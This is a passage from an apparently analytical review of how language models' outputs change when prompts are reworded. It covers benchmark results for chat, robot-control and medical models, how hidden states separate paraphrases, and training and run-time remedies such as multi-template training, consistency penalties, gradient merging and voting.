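At the other extreme, if the variants were all equally hard and GPT-5's failures depended only on the underlying request, it would pass or fail each group as a whole and score 95.9%. Its real score lies between the two extremes. Some requests are hard for GPT-5 in any version, but many of its failures are scattered across groups, and scattered failures lower reliable@10 whatever their cause.

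One possible cause of the drop is randomness. The researchers had the models choose the most probable token where possible, but Rabanser and colleagues note that companies don't let users set the randomness of their reasoning models. Running the original prompt ten times would show how much of the drop occurs without rewording. The researchers recognise this as a separate measurement, which other work calls pass^k.

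The effect of plain rewording is much smaller than the headline figure. GPT-5 passed both the original and one rewording in 93.3% of cases, so a single rewording turned about 2.7% of its successes into failures. With three rewordings, that share rose to 5.7%, compared with 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, and 3.5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

GPT-5 passed the original but failed at least one variant in 17.5% of groups. In 5.5% of groups, it failed a plain rewording. In the other 12%, it passed every rewording but failed a variant with an added or altered requirement. Less than a third of the drop therefore involves paraphrasing. The researchers suggest that added and altered requirements make a response harder to plan and carry out. This seems right, but it is a different weakness from failing to recognise the same task in new words.

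A pilot experiment on Qwen3-8B shows how a small change to an instruction can make a model fail. The experiment used 48 requests with a word limit and varied the limit from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make the model fail many requests that it had passed. Changing the number changes the task, so these failures don't violate invariance to wording. They are still hard to defend in a system meant to handle any new task, because hardly anyone would expect a limit of 610 words to be harder to meet than a limit of 600.

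The relative drops also make older models look more erratic than they are. GPT-3.5 Turbo, with an accuracy of 61.6%, would have a reliable@10 below 1% if its failures were independent, so its fall of 54.7% is not directly comparable with GPT-5's fall of 18.3%. One way to adjust for this is to put each model's reliable@10 on a scale where 0% is the score that independent failures would give and 100% is the model's accuracy on the originals. GPT-5 is at 42% on this scale and GPT-3.5 Turbo is at 45%. By this rough standard, GPT-5 is more dependable because it fails less often, and its remaining failures are about as scattered as the older model's.

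The scoring limits what these results can show in two ways. If a model fails the original prompt, the whole group counts as a failure even if the model passes every variant, so the measure can detect losses from rewording but not gains. The program also checks only the stated requirements. A 450-word post about sleep passes even if its advice is useless, so the test can't show whether rewording makes the content better or worse. The variants seem sound, since an automatic checker caught 2,997 of 3,000 prompts that the researchers had deliberately spoiled, although accidental flaws may be harder to catch.

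### Decisions that barely changed

In contrast, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, from October 2026, found no reliable effect of paraphrase. It studies choices between protecting a living being in little danger and saving an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, rain begins to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would bring under cover first. Four human raters always chose the object, while the models often chose the person or animal.

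Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once, and 262 rewrites passed the equivalence checks. Four models then answered each of these rewrites four times. The table shows how often they chose the living being, as a percentage.

| Model | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7 | 11.7 | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4 | 19.5 | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
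| Kimi K3 | 16.7 | 15.7 | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6 | 73.0 | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with no effect, but the intervals also include changes large enough to matter in practice. DeepSeek V4 Pro's includes a fall of six points from a rate of less than 15%, and Jev 1.13's includes a fall of 22 points. The intervals are wide because many of the 262 prompts are variations on the same 34 scenes, so they carry much less information than 262 unrelated prompts would.

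They also describe overall rates, which can stay the same while choices on individual prompts change. The study treats neither choice as correct, so it tests whether a preference is stable, not whether answers stay equally good.

This result is more informative than most tests of paraphrase because the researchers also changed the facts, using a separate set of ten prompts in which the living being faced the greater danger. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13 chose it every time, and GLM 5.3 Flash did so in 95% of answers. The stability under paraphrase therefore doesn't come from ignoring what the prompt describes. Ten prompts are too few to estimate the rate of a rare error, but three of the four models went from choosing the living being in about one answer in six to choosing it in nearly all answers.

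The rewrites were also tightly controlled. Gemini had to keep every number, every physical detail and the order of the two options, and could not add anything. Users who described the same scene in their own words would leave things out, change the order and add details. The researchers warn that arbitrary rewording may still have an effect.

### Robots that learned one phrase per task

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies models that control robots. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and language and train it further on a small number of recorded demonstrations, which are expensive to make. The standard benchmark uses identical instructions for training and testing, so Kim and colleagues wrote 4,092 paraphrases that the models had not seen and tested the models on them in simulation. All tasks start from the same scene, so the model can identify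 the task only from the instruction.

| Model | Success with the training instruction (%) | Success with paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on the tested tasks | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1 | 63.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, with its language part frozen | 78.6 | 39.1 |

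Six of the seven configurations had almost perfect scores on the standard benchmark, but VLA-Adapter, which came second there, lost more than half its successes when instructions were reworded. Renaming objects lowered success the most. The first OpenVLA-OFT model succeeded 90.0% of the time when the paraphrase kept the object's name, but only 41.7% when it used a synonym, such as "cooktop" for "stove". Rewording the action mattered less. Kim and colleagues point out that a stove allows only a few actions, so a model that has identified the stove can often guess the action.

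They also checked whether the robots attempted the right task clumsily or moved along a different path. For each task, they averaged the movements of successful runs and measured how far each failed run strayed from that average. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures strayed further than any successful run had. Most failures therefore came from not recognising the task rather than from poor control of the arm.

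Some of the paraphrases are debatable. One category replaces "turn on the stove" with the question "Is the stove heating up?", and another with the remark "The stove is still off". A person might take either as a hint, but a robot could reasonably do nothing in response to the question. Success was about 48% in these two categories, compared with 82.7% when the wording of the action stayed the same. Leaving them out would shrink the drops somewhat, but the models also failed on simple synonyms.

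The researchers weighted each success by how much the new instruction differed from the original in vocabulary and sentence structure, to separate easy paraphrases from hard ones. This lowered VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3 to 36.1 and π0.5's only from 71.4 to 65.4. VLA-Adapter's successes were thus more concentrated on paraphrases close to the training phrase than π0.5's were.

### Why the results differ

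Differences in training explain much of the gap between the robots and the general-purpose models. A chat model's training data includes many names for a stove, in many kinds of request. The robot models were built from language models trained on similarly varied text, but they then learned their tasks from a small set of fixed phrases. Quadrupling the number of tasks didn't help OpenVLA-OFT, probably because each task still came with its own fixed phrase. These results suggest that narrow further training can make a model depend on wording, but they are little evidence of how a general assistant handles a paraphrase.

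Rewording can also do more harm when a task is longer. An agent that must complete 20 steps, each with a 0.5% chance of going wrong, succeeds about 90% of the time. If an awkward instruction raises that chance to 1%, success falls to 82%, and R is about 0.90. A rise of half a percentage point would be very hard to detect in a test with one question and one answer. This may partly explain why agents lost more to rewording than GPT-5 lost to a single rewording on IFEval++, though the two tests also used different models and paraphrases.

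The scoring method alone can determine whether a model appears sensitive to wording. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury gave eight small open models 4,000 short news articles and asked for each article's category and some supporting phrases in JSON. They wrote one prompt and three paraphrases of it with identical requirements. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained usable JSON, averaged over three runs.

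| Model | Original prompt | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7 | 14.8 | 27.8 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6 | 31.2 | 97.9 | 30.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.1 | 96.0 | 97.5 | 96.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.2 | 28.9 | 88.6 | 14.1 |

Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually gave the same category under every paraphrase, with agreement often above 90%. Hua and colleagues' LLM judge would therefore rate both models as robust, but a company whose software must read the JSON could not use them with some wordings.

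The collapse is too large to be random, since each prompt's average covers 12,000 replies. But the researchers cut every reply off at 150 tokens. If a paraphrase led a model to explain first, the limit may have ended the reply before the JSON. That would still be an effect of wording, though an easier one to fix. No paraphrase was bad for every model. The second worked well for Qwen2.5-7B but ruined most of Llama-3-8B's replies, so a developer could not have picked a safe wording by testing it on another model.

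These are small models, and the best current ones probably produce valid JSON far more reliably. Open-ended tasks raise a different problem because they have no single answer that could stay the same across wordings. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, to describe creatures from other planets. Three LLM judges counted how many of ten features, such as symmetry and movement, differed in kind from those of animals on Earth. *AlienBench* reports that scores are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, so it averages them over six prompts.

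Longer descriptions tend to score higher on this benchmark because they mention more features, so a wording that encourages detail can raise a model's score without making its ideas any stranger. The six prompts also ask for different things, such as a creature from a planet without light, so averaging over them covers different tasks more than different wordings of the same task. The finding suggests that wording still matters in the GPT-6 generation of models, but it doesn't show that users get worse answers.

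### Medical questions and the words of real users

Language models wrote the variants in the agent tests, IFEval++ and the study of protective choices, using fluent, complete sentences. Real users misspell words, hedge, leave things out and write in dialects or second languages, and in medicine these differences in wording can have serious consequences.

Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, tested models on medical exam questions after replacing terms with synonyms or rearranging sentences. The models tended to handle simple substitutions but often failed when the sentence structure changed. One question described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough, wheezing and a barrel chest. Given the original wording, the model diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and returned the JSON fields it had been told to use. With synonyms, it gave the same diagnosis but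 used the wrong field names. With the sentences rearranged, it chose pulmonary oedema, which calls for different treatment.

The study is weak evidence about current assistants because its models include GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and BioBERT, which predates instruction tuning. Some of its automatically generated synonyms are also wrong. One replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the body, with "stethoscope", the instrument used for it. Some changed answers may be reasonable responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

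The substitutions also replace common terms with technical ones, such as "fever" with "pyrexia" and "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", which makes them a poor test of how well a model handles patients' language. A patient is much more likely to write "I can't catch my breath". A model could handle every clinical synonym and still do badly with everyday descriptions, which vary more and appear less often in medical texts.

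Misspellings seem to matter less than irrelevant sentences. Alkaeed cites earlier work in which GPT-4's score on medical questions stayed at 0.84 after three changes to individual characters. In the same work, irrelevant sentences lowered performance by 20% for a Llama 2 model and 38% for a Mistral model, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more stable. Patients' messages are full of irrelevant details, so this result may be a better guide to real use than the one on spelling errors, though all of these models are now old.

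Paraphrases are also harder to define here. "I have a fever" and "I think I might have had a fever last night" differ in tone, certainty and timing. A good doctor would respond to them differently, perhaps by asking whether the patient had taken a temperature. Alkaeed gives "sharp chest pain" and "chest discomfort" as phrasings that can lead to conflicting diagnoses, but the two may reasonably point to different causes. A test that required the same answer to both would reward a model for ignoring medical information.

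Dialect can carry meaning of this kind. In African American English, "my chest be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back, whereas "my chest hurting" means that it hurts now. A model that reads the first as a mistake for "my chest is hurting" misses that the pain recurs. Correcting users' English before answering would remove some of the meaning as well as harmless variation. Second-language errors cause fewer problems when the meaning is clear, as in "I have fever since three days", but a wrong tense or a missing negative can leave even a careful reader unsure what happened.

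### Who bears the errors

An overall score cannot show whether failures fall evenly on users. Take the highest ratio among the 15 agents, 0.96. The agent might lose 4% of its successes with every kind of user. It might also lose nothing with nine tenths of users and 40% with the remaining tenth, since

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

The second agent would be close to useless for anyone in the smaller group who needed it to act alone. Neither the agent tests nor IFEval++ could distinguish the two agents, because their paraphrases aren't associated with particular groups of users. IFEval++ is also only in English. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* suggests that tests in other languages could show how fair models are to users from different backgrounds.

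The same failure rate can also harm some people more than others. A patient who gets the wrong advice may be unable to recognise it, and so have no reason to try another wording. Long-time users learn which phrasings work, so the remaining failures are likely to affect newcomers more, including many who turn to a model because they can't easily get help elsewhere.

Measuring this would require instructions written by the people concerned. Testers could describe a situation in pictures, or in the participant's first language, so that nobody copies English wording from the description. Members of each group would then write their own requests. Testers would run each request several times, to separate the effect of wording from chance, and score every answer by the same standard. If the model failed on 2% of one group's requests and 5% of another's, testers would need about 590 independent requests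 from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. Since requests from one person are not independent, the study would need hundreds of participants per group.

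## Why wording affects the output, and whether training can prevent it

A language model's design does not guarantee that two paraphrases will get the same answer. The model converts each prompt into lists of numbers, transforms them through successive layers of calculation, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Different wordings produce different tokens, and therefore different numbers, so their answers match only if the calculation cancels out the differences that don't matter. Researchers have several explanations for why it often fails to do so, and most of the training remedies follow from one or another of them.

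### Why paraphrases stay apart inside a model

One explanation for why wording affects the output is that models give prompts more similar hidden states (the numbers that represent a prompt partway through the calculation) when they share words than when they share a meaning. Sadrieh's master's thesis, which compares several training remedies, cites Aissi and colleagues for this finding. For example, "Correct the spelling in this sentence" shares most of its words with "Correct the grammar in this sentence", which is a different task, but few with its paraphrase, "Fix any misspelt words here". If hidden states follow the shared words, later layers have to represent the paraphrases similarly while keeping the two tasks distinct.

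*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* approaches the problem with calculus. It treats the model as a function that takes a hidden state h and returns log π(y | h), the logarithm of the probability that the next token is y. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states of two paraphrases, and let g be the gradient at h₀, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each number in h₀ changes. A first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces the function near h₀ with a straight-line approximation, gives

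log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

The product on the right cannot be larger than the length of g times the distance between the hidden states, so, as far as the approximation holds,

|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either the distance between paraphrases or the gradient were close to zero, the wording could hardly affect the answer. The researchers measured both in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using twelve prompt templates. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not by enough to stop the limit on the wording's effect from rising. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. The researchers conclude that language models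 disperse paraphrases instead of clustering them.

The output can change much less than the limit allows. If g is (0.1, 0) and the hidden states differ by (0, 70), the limit is 7 but the predicted change is zero, because the states differ only in a direction that doesn't affect the answer. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only over short distances, and 70 may be too far. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven too, because the researchers scaled its vectors to length one, so no two can be more than 2 apart. They evidently did not scale the language model's vectors, since a distance of 70 would then be impossible. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, which can increase the distance between two of them even if their directions stay the same.

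An intervention in the same study is more persuasive. The researchers ran a model on one paraphrase, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from another paraphrase, and let the calculation continue. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average difference in log probability between the paraphrases fell from 2.49 to 1.66 when they replaced the state a quarter of the way through the model, and to 0.73 when they replaced it three quarters of the way through. The later replacement reduced a typical twelvefold difference in probability to a twofold one. Wording therefore affects the answer through these hidden states. But copying in the hidden state from a prompt for a different task would probably bring the outputs together as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the model separates paraphrases more than it should.

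Part of the measured difference may also be a scoring effect of the kind Hua and colleagues described. Some of the twelve templates end with "Answer:", which makes a letter the natural next token, while others end after the last option.

### Phrases that training ties to tasks

A model can also learn to associate a particular phrase with a particular task. If "Pick one category for the following text" introduces thousands of classification examples in training, the model can learn to classify whenever that phrase appears, without learning what the words mean in other combinations. The robots that failed to find the stove when someone called it a cooktop are an extreme case.

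*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* offers some support for the idea that the model relies on familiar phrases. Sun and colleagues used Flan-T5's hidden states, taken just before it wrote the first token of an answer, to measure how far each new instruction lay from the nearest one in the training data. The new instructions for MMLU lay closer to familiar ones than those for BIG-bench did, and they also reduced accuracy less. However, the two benchmarks' instructions also differed in how specific they were. The accuracy gap between familiar and new instructions didn't shrink as the model grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

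In an analysis of 132,000 prompt variants, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* found that specialist terms and explicit action words were associated with more stable results, and that variants with higher average performance gave less variable results. The second pattern is partly arithmetic, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary.

### When no wording is best for every example

If a model simply handled some templates badly, a developer could find those templates and avoid them. To see how much of the problem this would solve, Sadrieh compares two gaps between the best and worst wording, one for the dataset as a whole and one for each example separately:

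interaction share = 1 − (gap in average scores over the dataset) / (average gap on individual examples)

In the earlier ten-question example, the gap over the dataset was zero and the average gap per question was 0.4, so the interaction share is 100%. If the same wording did better on every question where the two differed, the share would be zero.

Sadrieh's 54% is the average of this share over 11 datasets and four models. The share ranged from 15% on HellaSwag, where a few templates were bad for nearly every example, to more than 70% on two harder tasks. It would be close to 100% for a model that guessed at random, because individual answers would change with the template while the averages stayed about the same. Some of the 54% may therefore reflect guessing on hard questions. Even so, a large part of the sensitivity would remain after choosing a better template, because the best template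 differs between examples.

### Training on many wordings

The simplest remedy is to train on several wordings of each task. If an input has k wordings x₁ to x_k with the same correct answer y, the developer minimises

L = −(1/k) × Σᵢ log P(y | xᵢ)

which is lowest when the model gives the correct answer a high probability under every wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested this and other methods on two Llama and two Qwen models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose tasks the models had not seen.

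For the two small models, training on many templates greatly improved scores with the worst template. When the templates varied between batches but not within them, the average ROUGE-L score with the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.308 to 0.449 for the smallest Qwen model. Training the single-template models for five passes over the data, to match the number of steps, did not make up the difference. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, several multi-template methods made the worst case significantly worse. With every method, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of the models' performance.

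The order of the training examples mattered less than the variety of templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik found the most reliable worst-case gains with one template per batch. In his thesis, Sadrieh instead recommends shuffling all templates and examples together, which gave the highest average score on three of the four models. In both studies, the worst multi-template arrangement was to put every wording of an example into the same batch. Sadrieh also varied the number of templates per dataset from one to about six in the thesis and found that the first few additions helped most. Choosing a single good template could not replace using several, because the best template for one model was also the best for another on only about 30% of datasets.

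### Penalising different answers to paraphrases

A more direct method is to penalise the model whenever its answers to two paraphrases differ. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (PPCL) adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

L = −log P(y | x₁) − log P(y | x₂) + λ × JS(p₁, p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers under the two wordings, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from their average m:

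JS(p₁, p₂) = ½ Σ p₁(a) log(p₁(a) / m(a)) + ½ Σ p₂(a) log(p₂(a) / m(a)), summed over the answers a

Suppose the answer can be "Yes" or "No", the correct answer is "Yes", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.2 under the other. The average distribution is 0.55 for "Yes" and 0.45 for "No". With natural logarithms, the two sums are about 0.293 and 0.258, and the divergence is their average, about 0.28. The table compares this case with two others.

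| Case | "Yes" under wording 1 | "Yes" under wording 2 | Ordinary loss | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wordings disagree | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.71 | 0.28 |
| Both answers are right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Both answers are wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.61 | 0 |

The divergence is zero when the two answers match, whether they are right or wrong, so only the ordinary loss trains the model to answer correctly. The ordinary loss also pulls both wordings towards the same answer, so the penalty adds little. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that training on many templates already reduced the divergence on the training tasks by a factor of two to five.

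Sun and colleagues propose a similar remedy that trains only a few added parameters, and they report better results with new wordings. Developers also use the idea of consistent responses to counter manipulative framing.

PPCL has not transferred well. For both Llama models in Sadrieh's thesis, it produced the lowest divergence of any method on new examples from the training tasks, but lost this advantage on new tasks. It achieved the best scores on the larger Llama model but did worse than a single-template baseline on both Qwen models. In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) tested a similar penalty as one of five remedies for sensitivity to layout, and found that it gave lower accuracy and a wider spread than training on varied layouts without the penalty.

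The penalty also does not discourage missed changes, because it applies only to pairs of prompts that should have the same answer and so never rewards the model for telling prompts apart. Only the ordinary loss can discourage missed changes, and only if the training data include similar instructions with different correct answers.

### Pulling paraphrases together and pushing other prompts apart

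Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) acts on the hidden states instead of the answers, and includes a term that separates prompts. For a prompt with hidden state h, it uses the hidden state h⁺ of a paraphrase and the hidden states h⁻ of prompts with other meanings:

L = −log [ exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

The similarity s is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction, and τ, which Sadrieh sets at 0.05, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. If the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 and two other prompts each have 0.8, the loss is about 0.24. If all three have 0.9, it rises to 1.10. Training adds this loss to the ordinary training loss.

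Whether this protects against both errors depends on which prompts the developer pushes apart. In Sadrieh's version, the contrasting prompts always contain a different example from the original prompt. One of them has the same template as the original, so the model learns that the same instruction means different things when applied to different inputs. The training never contrasts two tasks on the same input, which would teach the model to notice a changed instruction.

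CoIN achieved its immediate aim at the end of the correct answer, where the similarity between paraphrases exceeded the similarity between different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for any other method. The advantage almost vanished on the Qwen models and reversed on the Llama models when similarity was measured at the end of the prompt, before the answer appears. This is probably because paraphrases in the training data share an answer and the contrasting prompts have a different one, so the model can satisfy the objective by representing the answer regardless of the wording that led to it.

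Sadrieh then moved the objective to the end of the prompt. The separation there rose from 0.21 and 0.08 in the two small models to 0.61 in both. Accuracy hardly changed in one model and fell by 4.4 points in the other. Making the models group prompts by meaning did not make either less sensitive to wording, which is evidence against the simplest version of the first explanation. Grouping prompts by shared words may still accompany sensitivity. Neither study tuned CoIN's own settings, so tuning them might improve the results.

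### Merging conflicting updates

Training adjusts each parameter up or down according to a gradient, and different wordings of the same example can produce gradients with opposite signs. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Sadrieh found that at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, and that averaging the gradients reduced their size by about a fifth. The 57% is well below the 94% expected if five wordings had random, independent signs. The gradients of two wordings also had an average similarity of 0.54, so they pointed in broadly similar directions.

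Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, adapts a technique for combining separately trained models:

1. For each wording, discard the smallest 20% of the gradient's values.
2. For each parameter, add up the remaining values and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the values that have that sign.

If three wordings give a parameter the values +0.6, +0.4 and −0.4, ordinary averaging produces +0.2. Prompt-TIES produces +0.5 because it leaves out the negative value. A variant, Prompt-DARE, discards values at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

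On the two small models, where training could adjust every parameter, both methods roughly halved the variance of an example's score across wordings. Accuracy fell somewhat in the Llama model but was the best of any method in the Qwen model. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a much smaller set of added ones. Sadrieh suggests that merging parameter by parameter doesn't work on LoRA updates.

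The variance measure behind the halving excludes every example that the model gets wrong under all wordings. This is sensible for a single model, but if merging turns an answer that was sometimes right into one that is always wrong, the example drops out and the measured variance falls. Sadrieh inspected six unstable examples, including one that the merged model got wrong with every template. Accuracy changed too little for this to explain the whole gain, but the worst template's score hardly improved, so a user who happened to choose a poor wording gained less than the halving suggests.

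Merging also requires a separate gradient for each wording, which multiplies the memory that gradients take up. The method deliberately removes the minority signal, which may be noise when the wordings are true paraphrases. But if one wording carries an extra requirement, merging could remove what the model needed to learn about that requirement.

### Training on damaged instructions

Alajrami and colleagues tried a cruder remedy, damaging the training instructions but leaving the responses unchanged. They dropped, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, usually about a quarter of the words in an instruction. They trained four models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on mixtures with anywhere from none to all of the instructions damaged.

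Training on damaged instructions produced small and uneven gains. When every test instruction was damaged, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8% on MMLU after this training and 71.4% after training on clean instructions. The largest Qwen model scored 80.6% and 80.5%, respectively. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.9% on damaged instructions before any instruction tuning, 50.6% after clean tuning, and 54.8% after tuning with half the instructions damaged. Damaging the training instructions seems only to have prevented the loss that clean tuning caused.

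Their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are hard to interpret. Without tuning, the same Qwen model scored 79.9% on clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were damaged, and 42.7% when all of them were. More damage should not triple the score, so the calculation may be faulty.

In another experiment, Alajrami and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on instructions with all the words in random order. It scored about as well on ordinary benchmarks as it did after normal training (62.3% against 60.9% on BIG-bench Hard). They suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the input. That would make it robust to damaged instructions, but it can also cause a model to miss a change in an instruction's meaning.

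Some of their training examples may directly teach the model to miss changes in an instruction. When "shorter" was replaced with "new" in one instruction, the response to imitate was still the one written for the original request, so the model learned to shorten a paragraph when the instruction no longer asked for it. Typing errors don't cause this problem as long as a reader can tell which word was intended.

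### What a gain on paraphrases can show

All of these comparisons test models on wordings that are supposed to leave the answer unchanged. Sadrieh and Štefánik checked their templates by hand and removed those that changed the type of task. Seleznyov and colleagues varied only the layout, and Alajrami and colleagues scored every answer against the original instruction. The comparisons therefore measure oversensitivity, but they don't test whether models miss changes in wording that should change the answer.

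A gain on such tests could mean either that the model has learned what the wordings have in common or that it has learned to rely on the input. T0++ also learned from many templates, from a collection that Sadrieh and Štefánik largely reuse, and it still often missed changes in its instructions. Nobody can tell whether the variety made it miss fewer changes or more without a version of T0++ trained on one template per task.

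Measuring both errors before and after training would show whether a remedy is worth having. Suppose it cuts errors on paraphrases from 10% to 4% but raises missed changes from 5% to 20%. If a share s of altered instructions ask for a different task, the remedy reduces the total number of errors only when

6 × (1 − s) > 15 × s

or when s is below about 29%. A support tool that handles one fixed task might meet that condition easily. A general assistant, whose users often edit a request because they want something different, might not. Training on both kinds of pair, as Chen and colleagues did with synonyms and antonyms, might reduce both errors.

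### Remedies at run time and what they cost

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change how an application uses it. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) describes a method that needs both training and extra steps on every request. It trains a model to restate a question, write a paraphrase of it, and check that the paraphrase leads to the same answer before replying.

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average standard deviation of accuracy across three versions of a question fell from 0.22 to 0.16 on general knowledge, and accuracy rose slightly. On mathematics, the deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.20, but accuracy dropped from 73.8% to 68.5%. A Mistral model became more accurate at mathematics but slightly less consistent. The Llama results probably overstate the benefit, because Choi built the benchmark from questions that same model had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to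 the model would make it look more consistent on those questions.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested eight models of up to 9 billion parameters on 52 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, comparing remedies applied at run time with training. Their baseline was a prompt with two demonstrations, formatted in ten different layouts.

| Remedy | How it works | Models with a significantly smaller spread | Cost at run time |
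|---|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Subtracts each label's average log probability over a batch of inputs | 6 of 8 | Almost none |
| Template ensemble | Averages the answer probabilities over several layouts | 4 of 8 | One run per layout |
| LoRA training on varied layouts | Adjusts a small set of added weights | 1 of 8, and wider in another | None |

Batch calibration works when a layout makes one label too likely for every input. It can't fix a layout that favours "Yes" on some inputs and "No" on others, the kind of interaction Sadrieh measured. The method also assumes the labels are roughly balanced. If 90 of 100 emails really are complaints, it treats the model's frequent "Yes" as a bias and changes some right answers to wrong ones. When Seleznyov and colleagues made one label account for 90% of the examples, calibration's performance fell more than any other method's.

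LoRA training gave the highest accuracy but rarely made a model's answers more consistent across prompts. Training on many templates helped most in small models with every parameter trained, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. When Seleznyov and colleagues took the LoRA training data from a different source, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model with two demonstrations. They also tested a decoding method that penalises answers that change with slight changes to the input. It needs several runs per answer and ranked last on a measure that balances the labels.

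For classification, an application can also rank the probabilities of the permitted labels instead of letting the model write an answer. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, this reduced the standard deviation across layouts from about 16 points to 1.5. Hua and colleagues found instead that probability ranking was the unstable method, but their prompts had no demonstrations to show that a bare label should come next. Seleznyov and colleagues also used exact matching on the written answers, which may have marked some correct answers wrong.

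Larger models' scores varied less across layouts. On ten of the tasks, the average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16 to 19 for two of the small models. The larger models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks. Asking in several layouts and taking the most common answer reduced their averages to 1.8 and 2.8 points, respectively. This method doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it works with commercial services.

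Taking a majority vote over several wordings makes answers more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If a model answers a question correctly under 70% of wordings, a majority vote over five random wordings is right about 84% of the time, but if it is correct under only 30%, the vote is right about 16% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives under most wordings, so it improves overall accuracy only if most wordings work for most questions.

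It also requires five runs for every request, plus the work of producing the other wordings, whereas a developer trains the model only once. Demonstrations also add computation to every request because they lengthen the prompt. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that four demonstrations beat single-template training on average in only one of their four models, and that the best multi-template training did better still.

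Voting on the answers to several paraphrases of an instruction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it can't train the model to ignore its instructions. If the model detects a changed task under most wordings, the vote will reflect the change. But if the paraphraser always leaves out the word that changed the task, the vote will strongly favor the answer to the old task.
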